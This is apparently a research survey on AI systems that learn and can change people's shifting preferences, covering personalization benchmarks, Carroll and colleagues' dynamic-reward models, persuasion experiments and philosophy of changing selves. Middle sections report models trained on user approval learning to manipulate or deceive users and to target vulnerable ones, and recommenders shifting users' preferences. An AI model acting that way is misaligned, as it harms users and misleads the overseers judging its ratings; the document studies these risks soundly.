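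Without such changes, some models are easily misled by an old preference. In a test reported in *When Context Changes* (2026), a user mentioned a former preference and said it was no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave outdated answers 14.8 per cent of the time, which rose to 36.7 per cent when the remark was moved closer to the question. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, gave none in either position.

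HorizonBench is a harder test, because the user does not always say what has changed. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, using their survey of real people to set how often preferences changed. They then wrote 4,245 questions about which of five replies suits the user now. The relevant preference had changed in 59 per cent of them. The user mentions the life event behind the change, such as becoming a chief executive, but does not say at that point what they now prefer. One of the wrong replies fits the old preference if the user had expressed it earlier.

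The 25 models in the main test date from 2024 to early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored highest, at 52.8 per cent. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models chose it more often than that 25 per cent.

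However, average accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones (25.1 against 27.9 per cent). The models failed on nearly three quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences, so much of the difficulty comes from something other than change. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found two likely causes, using a benchmark that does not focus on change. Models did worse as histories grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly.

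The tendency towards outdated replies also varies with which of three AI models generated the HorizonBench questions. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2 per cent of errors on questions from OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on questions from the other two. The accuracy gap was more consistent, ranging from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three sets of questions. It widened to 5.7 points in a separate set with shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference within the past two weeks. Failures to update may therefore become more visible when the preference is easier to find.

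Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous event. Three people read what the user had said about each life event, and in 8 of the 60 cases most of them did not choose the intended new preference.

### One added sentence

Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and varied what the models could read before answering.

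| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversations | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle for these models. Adding a single sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon, which is good evidence that both models often failed to infer the change from the event. But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time even with that sentence. In a separate check, it identified the preference behind a single reply 82 per cent of the time, so its errors were not simply a failure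 to recognise what each reply offered.

### Retrieval and memory tools

Many assistants search past conversations for relevant passages instead of reading everything. On HorizonBench, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 52.1 per cent of the questions about changed preferences when it received the full history, 42.2 per cent when it received only the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords, and about 40 per cent when the search was by meaning instead. A conversation about a new job or a diagnosis may not mention the preference in question, so a search for that preference tends to miss it. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5 per cent of cases, while picking turns at random would have found it in 22.1 per cent.

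GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0, a tool that accumulates facts about the user (19.9 per cent), as with the full history (19.3 per cent). The two newer models did worse using their own notes than using the conversations, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why.

Newer memory systems are designed to store more than the user's words. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory made of beliefs about the user, each stored with its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. These labels would let the assistant keep old entries as a history of the user's preferences, without having to guess which of two contradictory entries is current.

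An assistant may remember a preference correctly and still not act on it. In tests reported in *Know It, Act on It* (2026), the best systems acted on at most two thirds of the preferences they remembered, and they did worst on preferences about health and therapy. One assistant stored a user's peanut allergy but ignored it when recommending a Thai dish. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes checking each draft answer for assumptions about the user that are no longer true.

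### When following works

Changing preferences are easiest to follow when people say that their preferences have changed. An assistant that suspects a change could ask, and the gains from one added sentence suggest the answer would often help. If people say nothing, the system needs to see their choices more often when their preferences change faster. In the example of Alice's 200 evenings, the best window left a typical error of about 8 percentage points. If the assistant saw only one evening a week, the error would be about 17 points even with the best window.

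More frequent data would not show whether Alice welcomes the change. When she asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, she meant to restrain her later choices. An assistant that discounts old data would give that request less weight each day and give more weight to her recent burger orders. Its developers could choose the γ that best predicts her next order, but that would not establish how long her request should stand.

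Alice's choices would not reveal what caused the change either. She may have come to prefer burgers by herself, or because the assistant kept suggesting them. Her orders could be identical in both cases, and a system that only follows her preferences would offer more burgers either way.

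## When the AI system changes the preferences it is learning

To represent an assistant that helped create Alice's taste for burgers, we need a model in which the assistant's actions can change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues built one by extending the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

### A reward function that can change

A DR-MDP is an MDP with an added set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which rates everything the system might do, including what it might do while the person is in a different cognitive state. The transition function becomes

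T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action a_t. Unlike in the basic assistance game, the system's actions can change θ as well as s.

A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing reward-learning methods cannot separate these things. A change in θ is therefore not always a change in preferences.

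To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened otherwise. The baseline here is a policy of inaction, π_noop. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The system does not have to intend this, because accidental side effects count too.

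### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either push conspiracy theories on a man called Bob or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. His ratings depend on which of the two he is at the time:

| | System does nothing | System pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

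Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives as events occur. If it never pushes, the total over H steps is 10H. If it always pushes, Bob rates the first push −100 and each later one 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Not pushing gives the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but pushing does over three (100 versus 30) and ten (800 versus 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, although he objects at the start.

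A stronger objection would only lengthen the horizon needed for pushing to win. If usual Bob rated a push at −1,000, that horizon would be 13 steps.

Adding Bob's cognitive state to the description of the world turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but someone still has to decide whose ratings to use as the reward. Using Bob's rating at each moment, the obvious choice, led to his conversion.

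Even accurate ratings show that Bob is better off converted only if both versions of him use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which assuming a shared scale leads to a stranger conclusion. A person's initial self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, however, constant inaction scores 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping scores 185. The system therefore chooses influence against the preference of both selves, because the influenced self rates both options higher.

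### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

A theorem in the same paper generalises the long-horizon part of Bob's case. It applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and two cognitive states, θ_0 and θ_1. The person starts in θ_0, and θ_1 is absorbing, so they cannot return. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average rating per step in the long run if the system follows policy π from state s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s′ be the state just after the influence, and let π₀ stand for any policy that never influences the person. If for some policy π and some positive ε

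r̄(π, s′, θ_1) − max r̄(π₀, s_0, θ_0) > ε,

where the maximum is over all such π₀, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximises ratings as they occur will influence the person.

The proof works because influencing someone brings a single loss but a gain at every later step. If changing someone loses 500 points in ratings and then earns one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after about 500 steps. Bob can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

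A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for any influence to increase the system's reward. But it can also leave out the reward that the system loses later because of its influence. In the paper's clickbait example, a trusting reader gives a news article 5 points and clickbait 8, but a single piece of clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and from then on she gives everything 2. A recommender that plans only one visit ahead chooses clickbait and earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points over ten visits, whereas news every time would have earned 50. A recommender that planned for all ten visits would show news nine times and clickbait on the last visit, earning 53.

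According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also discover ways of influencing users that take time to work, such as making them addicted.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender can act as if it had a long horizon even if it chooses each video separately, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. This can happen when its developers repeatedly retrain it on the sessions that its previous version produced, because its predictions then come to reflect how one video affects what the user watches later. If those predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real recommenders also filter and reorder their suggestions,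 and their predictions are imperfect.

### Eight choices of whose ratings count

If no horizon is safe, developers might instead change whose ratings the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Whose ratings it uses | Influence it invites | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes that lead to higher ratings later | Converts Bob over his initial objection |
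| Final reward | The person at the end | Anything the final self will approve of | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever serves the first self's wishes, including lock-in | Overrides later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Whatever that self would approve of | Treats development without the system as the standard |
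| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | None | Rules out helpful influence and may leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | Whatever that self would approve of | Someone has to select the right self |
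| ParetoUD | Every self, compared with inaction | Only influence that no self thinks worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

Initial reward ignores Bob's later ratings, but it removes the system's reason to influence him only if the system learns his reward function while he is his usual self. Its best policy is then to leave him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, its best policy is to keep pushing. Should he later return to his usual self by chance, the system would push him back, whatever he said at the time. Retraining the reward model may not free him from this lock-in, because converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

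An AI system that maximises a person's initial reward can also lead them to abandon the preferences that reward is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to take up poetry and then to continue, although by then he rates each step at −10.

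Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but the system can affect who does the judging. Even with a horizon of one step, pushing creates a converted Bob, who gives a reward of 100, while doing nothing leaves usual Bob, who gives 10. Under final reward, the system therefore pushes immediately, whereas real-time reward would not favour pushing over so short a horizon.

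Natural shifts reward tries to allow for personal growth without rewarding the system for causing it. It rates each action using the selves the person might have been at that time if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Usual Bob would have stayed as he was, so the system leaves him alone. Derek would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. If Bob's friends would have converted him anyway, the system would rate its pushes the way converted Bob does. The formula also requires probabilities that nobody can observe directly. Developers could estimate their averages from a randomly chosen group of people who don't use the system, but they couldn't estimate Alice's own probabilities this way.

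The last objective in the table starts from a property called unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total rating of policy π according to R_θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

In other words, no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. ParetoUD then selects one of the policies that pass this test. Any other passing policy that is better for one self is worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

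For Bob, only inaction passes the test. Each push leaves usual Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, and no gain to converted Bob can make up for that. The test also becomes stricter as systems get better at influencing people, because Θ contains every cognitive state the system could bring about. A system that could turn Bob into many different people would need all of them to agree. Inaction itself may not be well defined, since a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

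Seven of the eight objectives therefore either permit influence that someone could reasonably object to or leave the system with little to do. The eighth, privileged reward, avoids both problems only if the designer has already identified the right self. A more sophisticated formula probably wouldn't solve the problem, as another case in the paper illustrates. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. These numbers are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings and the transition probabilities has to treat the two cases alike. We could add information, such as whether the system misled Bob or whether Diana had asked for nudges, but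 then someone would have to decide which facts matter.

### Which objectives existing systems resemble

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Most deployed recommenders instead optimise only the next recommendation, which resembles myopic reward.

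RLHF is harder to classify because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each chatbot answer is one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, since training usually maximises only the next answer's score. If each token is a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues admit that this reading stretches the idea of preference change. If users rated every turn of their own conversations and developers trained for the total, the objective would be close to real-time reward. If developers instead learned a user's reward function once and then trained on long simulated conversations, it would be close to initial reward.

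These comparisons rest on three idealised assumptions. The system's record of the situation must reveal the person's cognitive state, different people in the same cognitive state must change in the same way, and training must cover the kinds of people the system will later encounter. Without these assumptions, a reward model mixes the judgments of many people in many cognitive states, and so works like a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

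In ordinary RLHF, the people who rate the answers are often not the system's users. Training then rewards influence over raters, and users are affected only if the same behaviour carries over to them. The comparison between RLHF and the DR-MDP objectives is therefore a loose analogy. It is much closer when developers train a system on feedback from its own users, because those users' ratings then determine the reward.

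### Adding balls to the urn

A system may have a reason to change people's preferences even if its only task is to predict them. Its influence is strongest while a taste is still forming. In the earlier population of Pólya urns, each urn starts with one red ball (a quiet evening) and one blue (a lively one). If an app adds one red ball at the start, the expected long-run share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it waits until an urn holds 50 balls of each colour, adding one red ball raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

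Now suppose that developers reward the app for predicting choices correctly after people's tastes have settled, and that it has enough data to know each person's share, p. As before, the best accuracy it can achieve is the average of max(p, 1 − p). For urns that start with a red balls and one blue, this average is

(a + 2^(−a)) / (a + 1).

| Red balls added at the start | Expected long-run share of red | Best achievable accuracy |
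|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding one red ball changes what people can expect to prefer but doesn't make them easier to predict. Adding eight raises the app's accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent because it makes people more predictable, even though the app has learned nothing more about them. If the urns already held 50 balls of each colour, adding eight red ones would raise the best achievable accuracy only from about 54 to 55 per cent.

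The app would do just as well by adding eight blue balls as eight red ones, so it has no incentive to favour quiet evenings over lively ones. Suppose it added red balls for a random half of its users and blue balls for the rest. The average share of quiet evenings across all users would stay at one half, the same as among people who never used the app. A developer who compared only these averages would find no influence, although nearly every user's taste had moved towards an extreme. The developer could detect the influence only by comparing how widely individual shares were spread among users and non-users. High accuracy would not alert the developer either, because developers normally take it as a sign that a system has learned well.

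### Systems that learned to influence simulated users

In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive in simulated recommender systems and found that recommenders trained over long horizons could learn to shift simulated users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The researchers had specified how those preferences would respond to recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show that real people respond in the same way. It is still largely unknown whether commercial recommenders have learned similar strategies.

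Language models can learn to exploit differences between users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users, equivalent to a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

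Even so small a group could affect training. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. A model that manipulated everyone would lower its average rating by 0.47. A model that recognised vulnerable users from their messages and manipulated only them would raise its average by 0.02 without lowering anyone else's rating. Such behaviour is also easy to miss. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

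These models were rewarded for ratings, so the experiment does not show that anyone's preferences would have changed. A user might approve of a manipulative answer and still want the same things as before. But the system can affect the people who rate it, which is what makes real-time reward risky.

### How long persuasion lasts

Most experiments with real people have used chatbots that researchers told to be persuasive, so they measure what AI systems can do to people rather than what training leads the systems to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that argued for one position. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

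Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they tested, including championship debaters. They asked 2,782 people for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

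Together, the two studies suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, but about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and topics. We also cannot tell whether the remaining 1.9 points will last.

In one smaller study, the effect did not fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that argued about moral judgments with a neutral one, in about 50 people. On an index of proportional change in the direction the chatbot argued for, the scores were 0.087 after the moral conversation and −0.020 after the neutral one. Two weeks later they were 0.158 and 0.030. Moral judgments are closer than policy opinions to what most people mean by values, so this result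 would matter if it were confirmed. But the later difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and only after the researchers removed two outliers, so the study needs a larger replication.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, people had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by an assistant that people were using for their own purposes. They built a general chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive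 conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

The difference seems to arise mainly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even then, people averaged only two or three such conversations each, although the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations of any kind each week. If the instructions affected only people who saw a mention,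 the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. If 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 study, it would still be about four times as large as the effect of hidden persuasion.

This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change people's opinions on a political issue they rarely discuss. It is much weaker evidence about everyday tastes. An assistant that orders Alice's dinner has a chance to influence her taste in food every evening, and a music recommender has a chance to influence a listener's taste with every song. These systems also choose what people experience, which resembles adding balls to an urn more than arguing does. Nobody had trained the chatbot in this experiment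 on its success at changing minds, so it could not learn from experience which approaches worked.

### Changed beliefs, changed preferences and changed behaviour

Suppose Alice orders more burgers after six months with her assistant. The assistant may have convinced her that burgers are healthier than she thought, which would change her beliefs but not how much she cares about her health. Her preferences may have changed, so that she cares less about health or enjoys burgers more. Or the assistant may have changed only her behaviour, by putting a burger at the top of the menu every evening. Her orders could be identical in all three cases, and a preference learner that used only those orders would infer a stronger preference for burgers each time.

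Most persuasion experiments measure support for a policy, which depends on both beliefs and preferences. Someone may come to support a basic income because they now think it would reduce poverty more, or because they now care more about poverty. There is some evidence that beliefs account for much of the change. In the experiments with debaters, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human's speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

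Researchers could separate changes in values from changes in factual beliefs more directly by fixing the facts in the question. They might ask whether someone would support a basic income if it cut poverty by a third and employment by 2 per cent. If a conversation changed people's answers to this question, it probably changed how they weigh poverty against employment. If it changed only their answers to the usual question, which doesn't specify the policy's effects, it more likely changed what they expect the policy to do. Researchers could also correct any false claims from the conversation and then ask again.

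Behaviour can change separately from attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points but raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. Many of the extra signatures therefore probably came from people acting on a preference they already had.

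There are too few data points to establish the researchers' conclusion that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the other. The 95 per cent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.6 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

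Changes in behaviour may also be brief. In the experiments with debaters and other persuaders, people could give part or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and values. They argue that AI systems will inevitably help to shape all of these, so alignment should mean governing that influence. The layers are useful for judging what an experiment has found. For example, a donation made minutes after a conversation may reflect only a short-term want. Of the studies described here, only the small one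 on moral judgments comes close to measuring values.

There is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions and actions, at least for a short time. The evidence that they cause lasting changes in what people want is weak, mainly because few researchers have looked for such changes where they seem most likely. Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to a recommender trained for long-term engagement or to one trained without regard to engagement. After several months, they would switch everyone to the same neutral system and measure people's choices repeatedly over the following year. If their measurements were as precise as those of Velez and colleagues, they would need roughly 5,700 people, somewhat more than twice as many as completed that study's final survey, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard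 deviations. A large platform could easily recruit that many users.

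## Whether any one version of a person's preferences has authority

Suppose researchers ran such an experiment and found that a recommender had permanently changed what its users wanted. They would know the size of the change, but not whether the users' old preferences or their new ones should guide the system from then on. A sceptic could turn this difficulty into an argument against value learning for anyone whose preferences are path-dependent:

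- Value learning needs a target that is correct whatever the learner does.
- A path-dependent person would have different preferences on different paths.
- No neutral fact makes the preferences on one path the correct ones.
- Value learning therefore has no target.

The demand for an independent target is partly reasonable, because a learner has to be able to get the answer wrong. Otherwise the app that made people predictable by adding balls to their urns would count as having learned their values. But the target doesn't have to be a single best answer. If Alice would be happy in a city on some paths and in a village on others, but miserable living alone on all of them, an assistant that arranged for her to live alone would be wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another acceptably without any theory of what is best for someone whose preferences change. They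 are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could do the same.

Some preferences depend on the path a person has taken, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them do. As with Alice's burgers, people on different paths might choose differently because their beliefs or circumstances differ, not because they want different things.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no neutral fact selects a path. Someone could deny this by holding that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone prefers. Alice's preferences could then be better on some paths than on others, just as her beliefs about astronomy could be. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds it implausible that there is one objectively correct set of utilities. Even if there were, a record of Alice's choices would not show which of her possible preferences came closest to it. Other philosophers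 have looked within the person's own life for a fact that selects a path.

### What earlier and later selves can claim

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young he had most wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues adapted this case for their story about a man called Derek. Some desires give us no reason to act once we lose them. If Alice plans to have ice cream tomorrow but no longer wants it when tomorrow comes, she has no reason to eat it. Parfit's ambition was different, because he had wanted to be a poet whether or not he went on wanting it. He asked whether that earlier desire gave him a reason to write poems now that he no longer wanted to.

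Richard Brandt, another philosopher, thought it would be strange for people to base decisions on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and describes a woman called Blandine who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and worked hard at school to have another way to earn a living. She recently lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. Now friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. She would not have the university place without her earlier sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to the ambition they were meant to serve. He also argues that people can be obliged to give weight to their past ambitions in this way.

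Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that personal identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, which come in degrees, and that weaker psychological connections make past commitments less binding. One of his best-known cases, which Pettigrew retells, concerns a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land. He signs a document giving it to the peasants and asks his wife to promise not to revoke it, even if he begs her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in the sense that matters, the man asking is not the man she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

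Alice's assistant is in a similar position to the wife, since Alice asked it to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. By Parfit's two conclusions, if Alice has changed a great deal, her earlier request binds her less, but she also has less standing to cancel it. The first favors ordering the burger and the second favors refusing, so the assistant could not decide what to do just from knowing how much she has changed.

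It may be unclear whether Alice has changed at all. Pettigrew imagines a lifelong atheist, Bill, who has always valued facing death without religion but is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed and he is tempted to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after spending days in front of a sculpture by Michelangelo. She is fatally injured on the way home and also asks for a priest. Her values have changed, so Pettigrew considers it permissible for her to call one. Bill and Brenda make the same request, though only Brenda's values have changed, and Alice's order for a burger could likewise be a lapse or a real change in her values.

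Alice may not be able to settle the matter by looking back later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know beforehand what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, will be like for them, and that afterwards they judge the experience by values it has changed. Paul suggests deciding whether to have such an experience by asking whether we want to discover who we would become. That may be a good way for Alice to decide for herself, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to rank the options for her.

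Pettigrew discusses a related problem that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people towards one of them. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. If the nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve only because of that change. Later approval may also not favour either option, since someone might be glad of the outcome whether or not she had children.

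### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision on behalf of the group by choosing the option with the highest value of

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ.

Here U_i is how highly self i rates the life that the option leads to, and α_i is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, she averages over the possible lives, using her current probabilities. The future selves are those she would become if she took that option.

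Pettigrew gives no ratings for Blandine, so suppose they are as follows. Her past self rates life in the band at 10 and physics at 1. Her present self rates the band at 2 and physics at 8. If she joined the band, she would partly recover her love of music and rate that life at 7. If she studied physics, she would find it duller than she hoped and rate it at 5.

| Weights on past, present and future | Band | Physics | Decision |
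|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | Physics |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | Physics |
| One third each | 6.3 | 4.7 | Band |
| 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | Band |

If Blandine gives her past self no weight, physics wins as long as her present self gets more than a quarter of the weight. If her past self gets a third, her present self needs more than 54 per cent.

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people may weight the preferences of their past, present and future selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, similar values, or sacrifices that benefited the present self. He denies that rationality requires equal weights, because a person who used them could feel alienated from her own decisions.

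As in a DR-MDP, the selves' ratings can be added only if they share a scale. Suppose Blandine gives her past self no weight and the other two equal weights. Physics then wins by 6.5 to 4.5. If every rating by the musician she might become were doubled, that musician would still rank all her options in the same order and make the same choices, but the band would win by 8 to 6.5. Choices alone therefore cannot determine the scale needed to add the ratings.

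Another objection is that the rule can recommend an option that no version of the person prefers. Pettigrew describes a choice between two novels, one about a pair of friends and one about a large group. Suppose the reader currently rates both at 5. Reading the book about the pair would put her in a good mood, and she would then rate it at 8 and the book about the group at 9. Reading the book about the group would depress her, and she would then rate it at 3 and the book about the pair at 2. Her present self is indifferent, and both possible future selves prefer the book about the group. With equal weights on her present and future ratings, the rule still recommends the book about the pair, by 6.5 to 4.

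Pettigrew accepts this consequence, although he admits that it can look paradoxical. It seems tolerable for a reader who wants to be cheered up, but it would be dangerous in an AI system that can affect people's ratings. Bob's usual self, for example, rates a push towards conspiracy theories at −100, while his converted self rates it at 100. Both rate being left alone at 10. If we take a weighted average of the two selves' ratings, the push scores higher than leaving Bob alone when the converted self has more than 55 per cent of the weight. If the system could get converted Bob to rate a push at 1,000, anything more than 10 per cent would be enough.

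Pettigrew's suggestion about similar values offers some protection, because converted Bob's ratings would get less weight the further they moved from usual Bob's. That weight would have to fall roughly in proportion to the rise in his ratings to prevent conversion no matter how enthusiastic he became. Whether it did would depend on how the designer measured the distance between two sets of values.

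### Appeals to an ideal self

Perhaps Alice's selves disagree only because each is ignorant or confused. In the 1980s, Peter Railton and other philosophers developed ideal-advisor theories, under which Alice's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her as she actually is. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a related target for AI systems. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they converged.

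Idealisation works well for plain mistakes. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, and most people would accept that his better-informed preference should count. This kind of correction doesn't change his underlying aims. An ideal advisor also has to resolve conflicts between aims, which is much harder.

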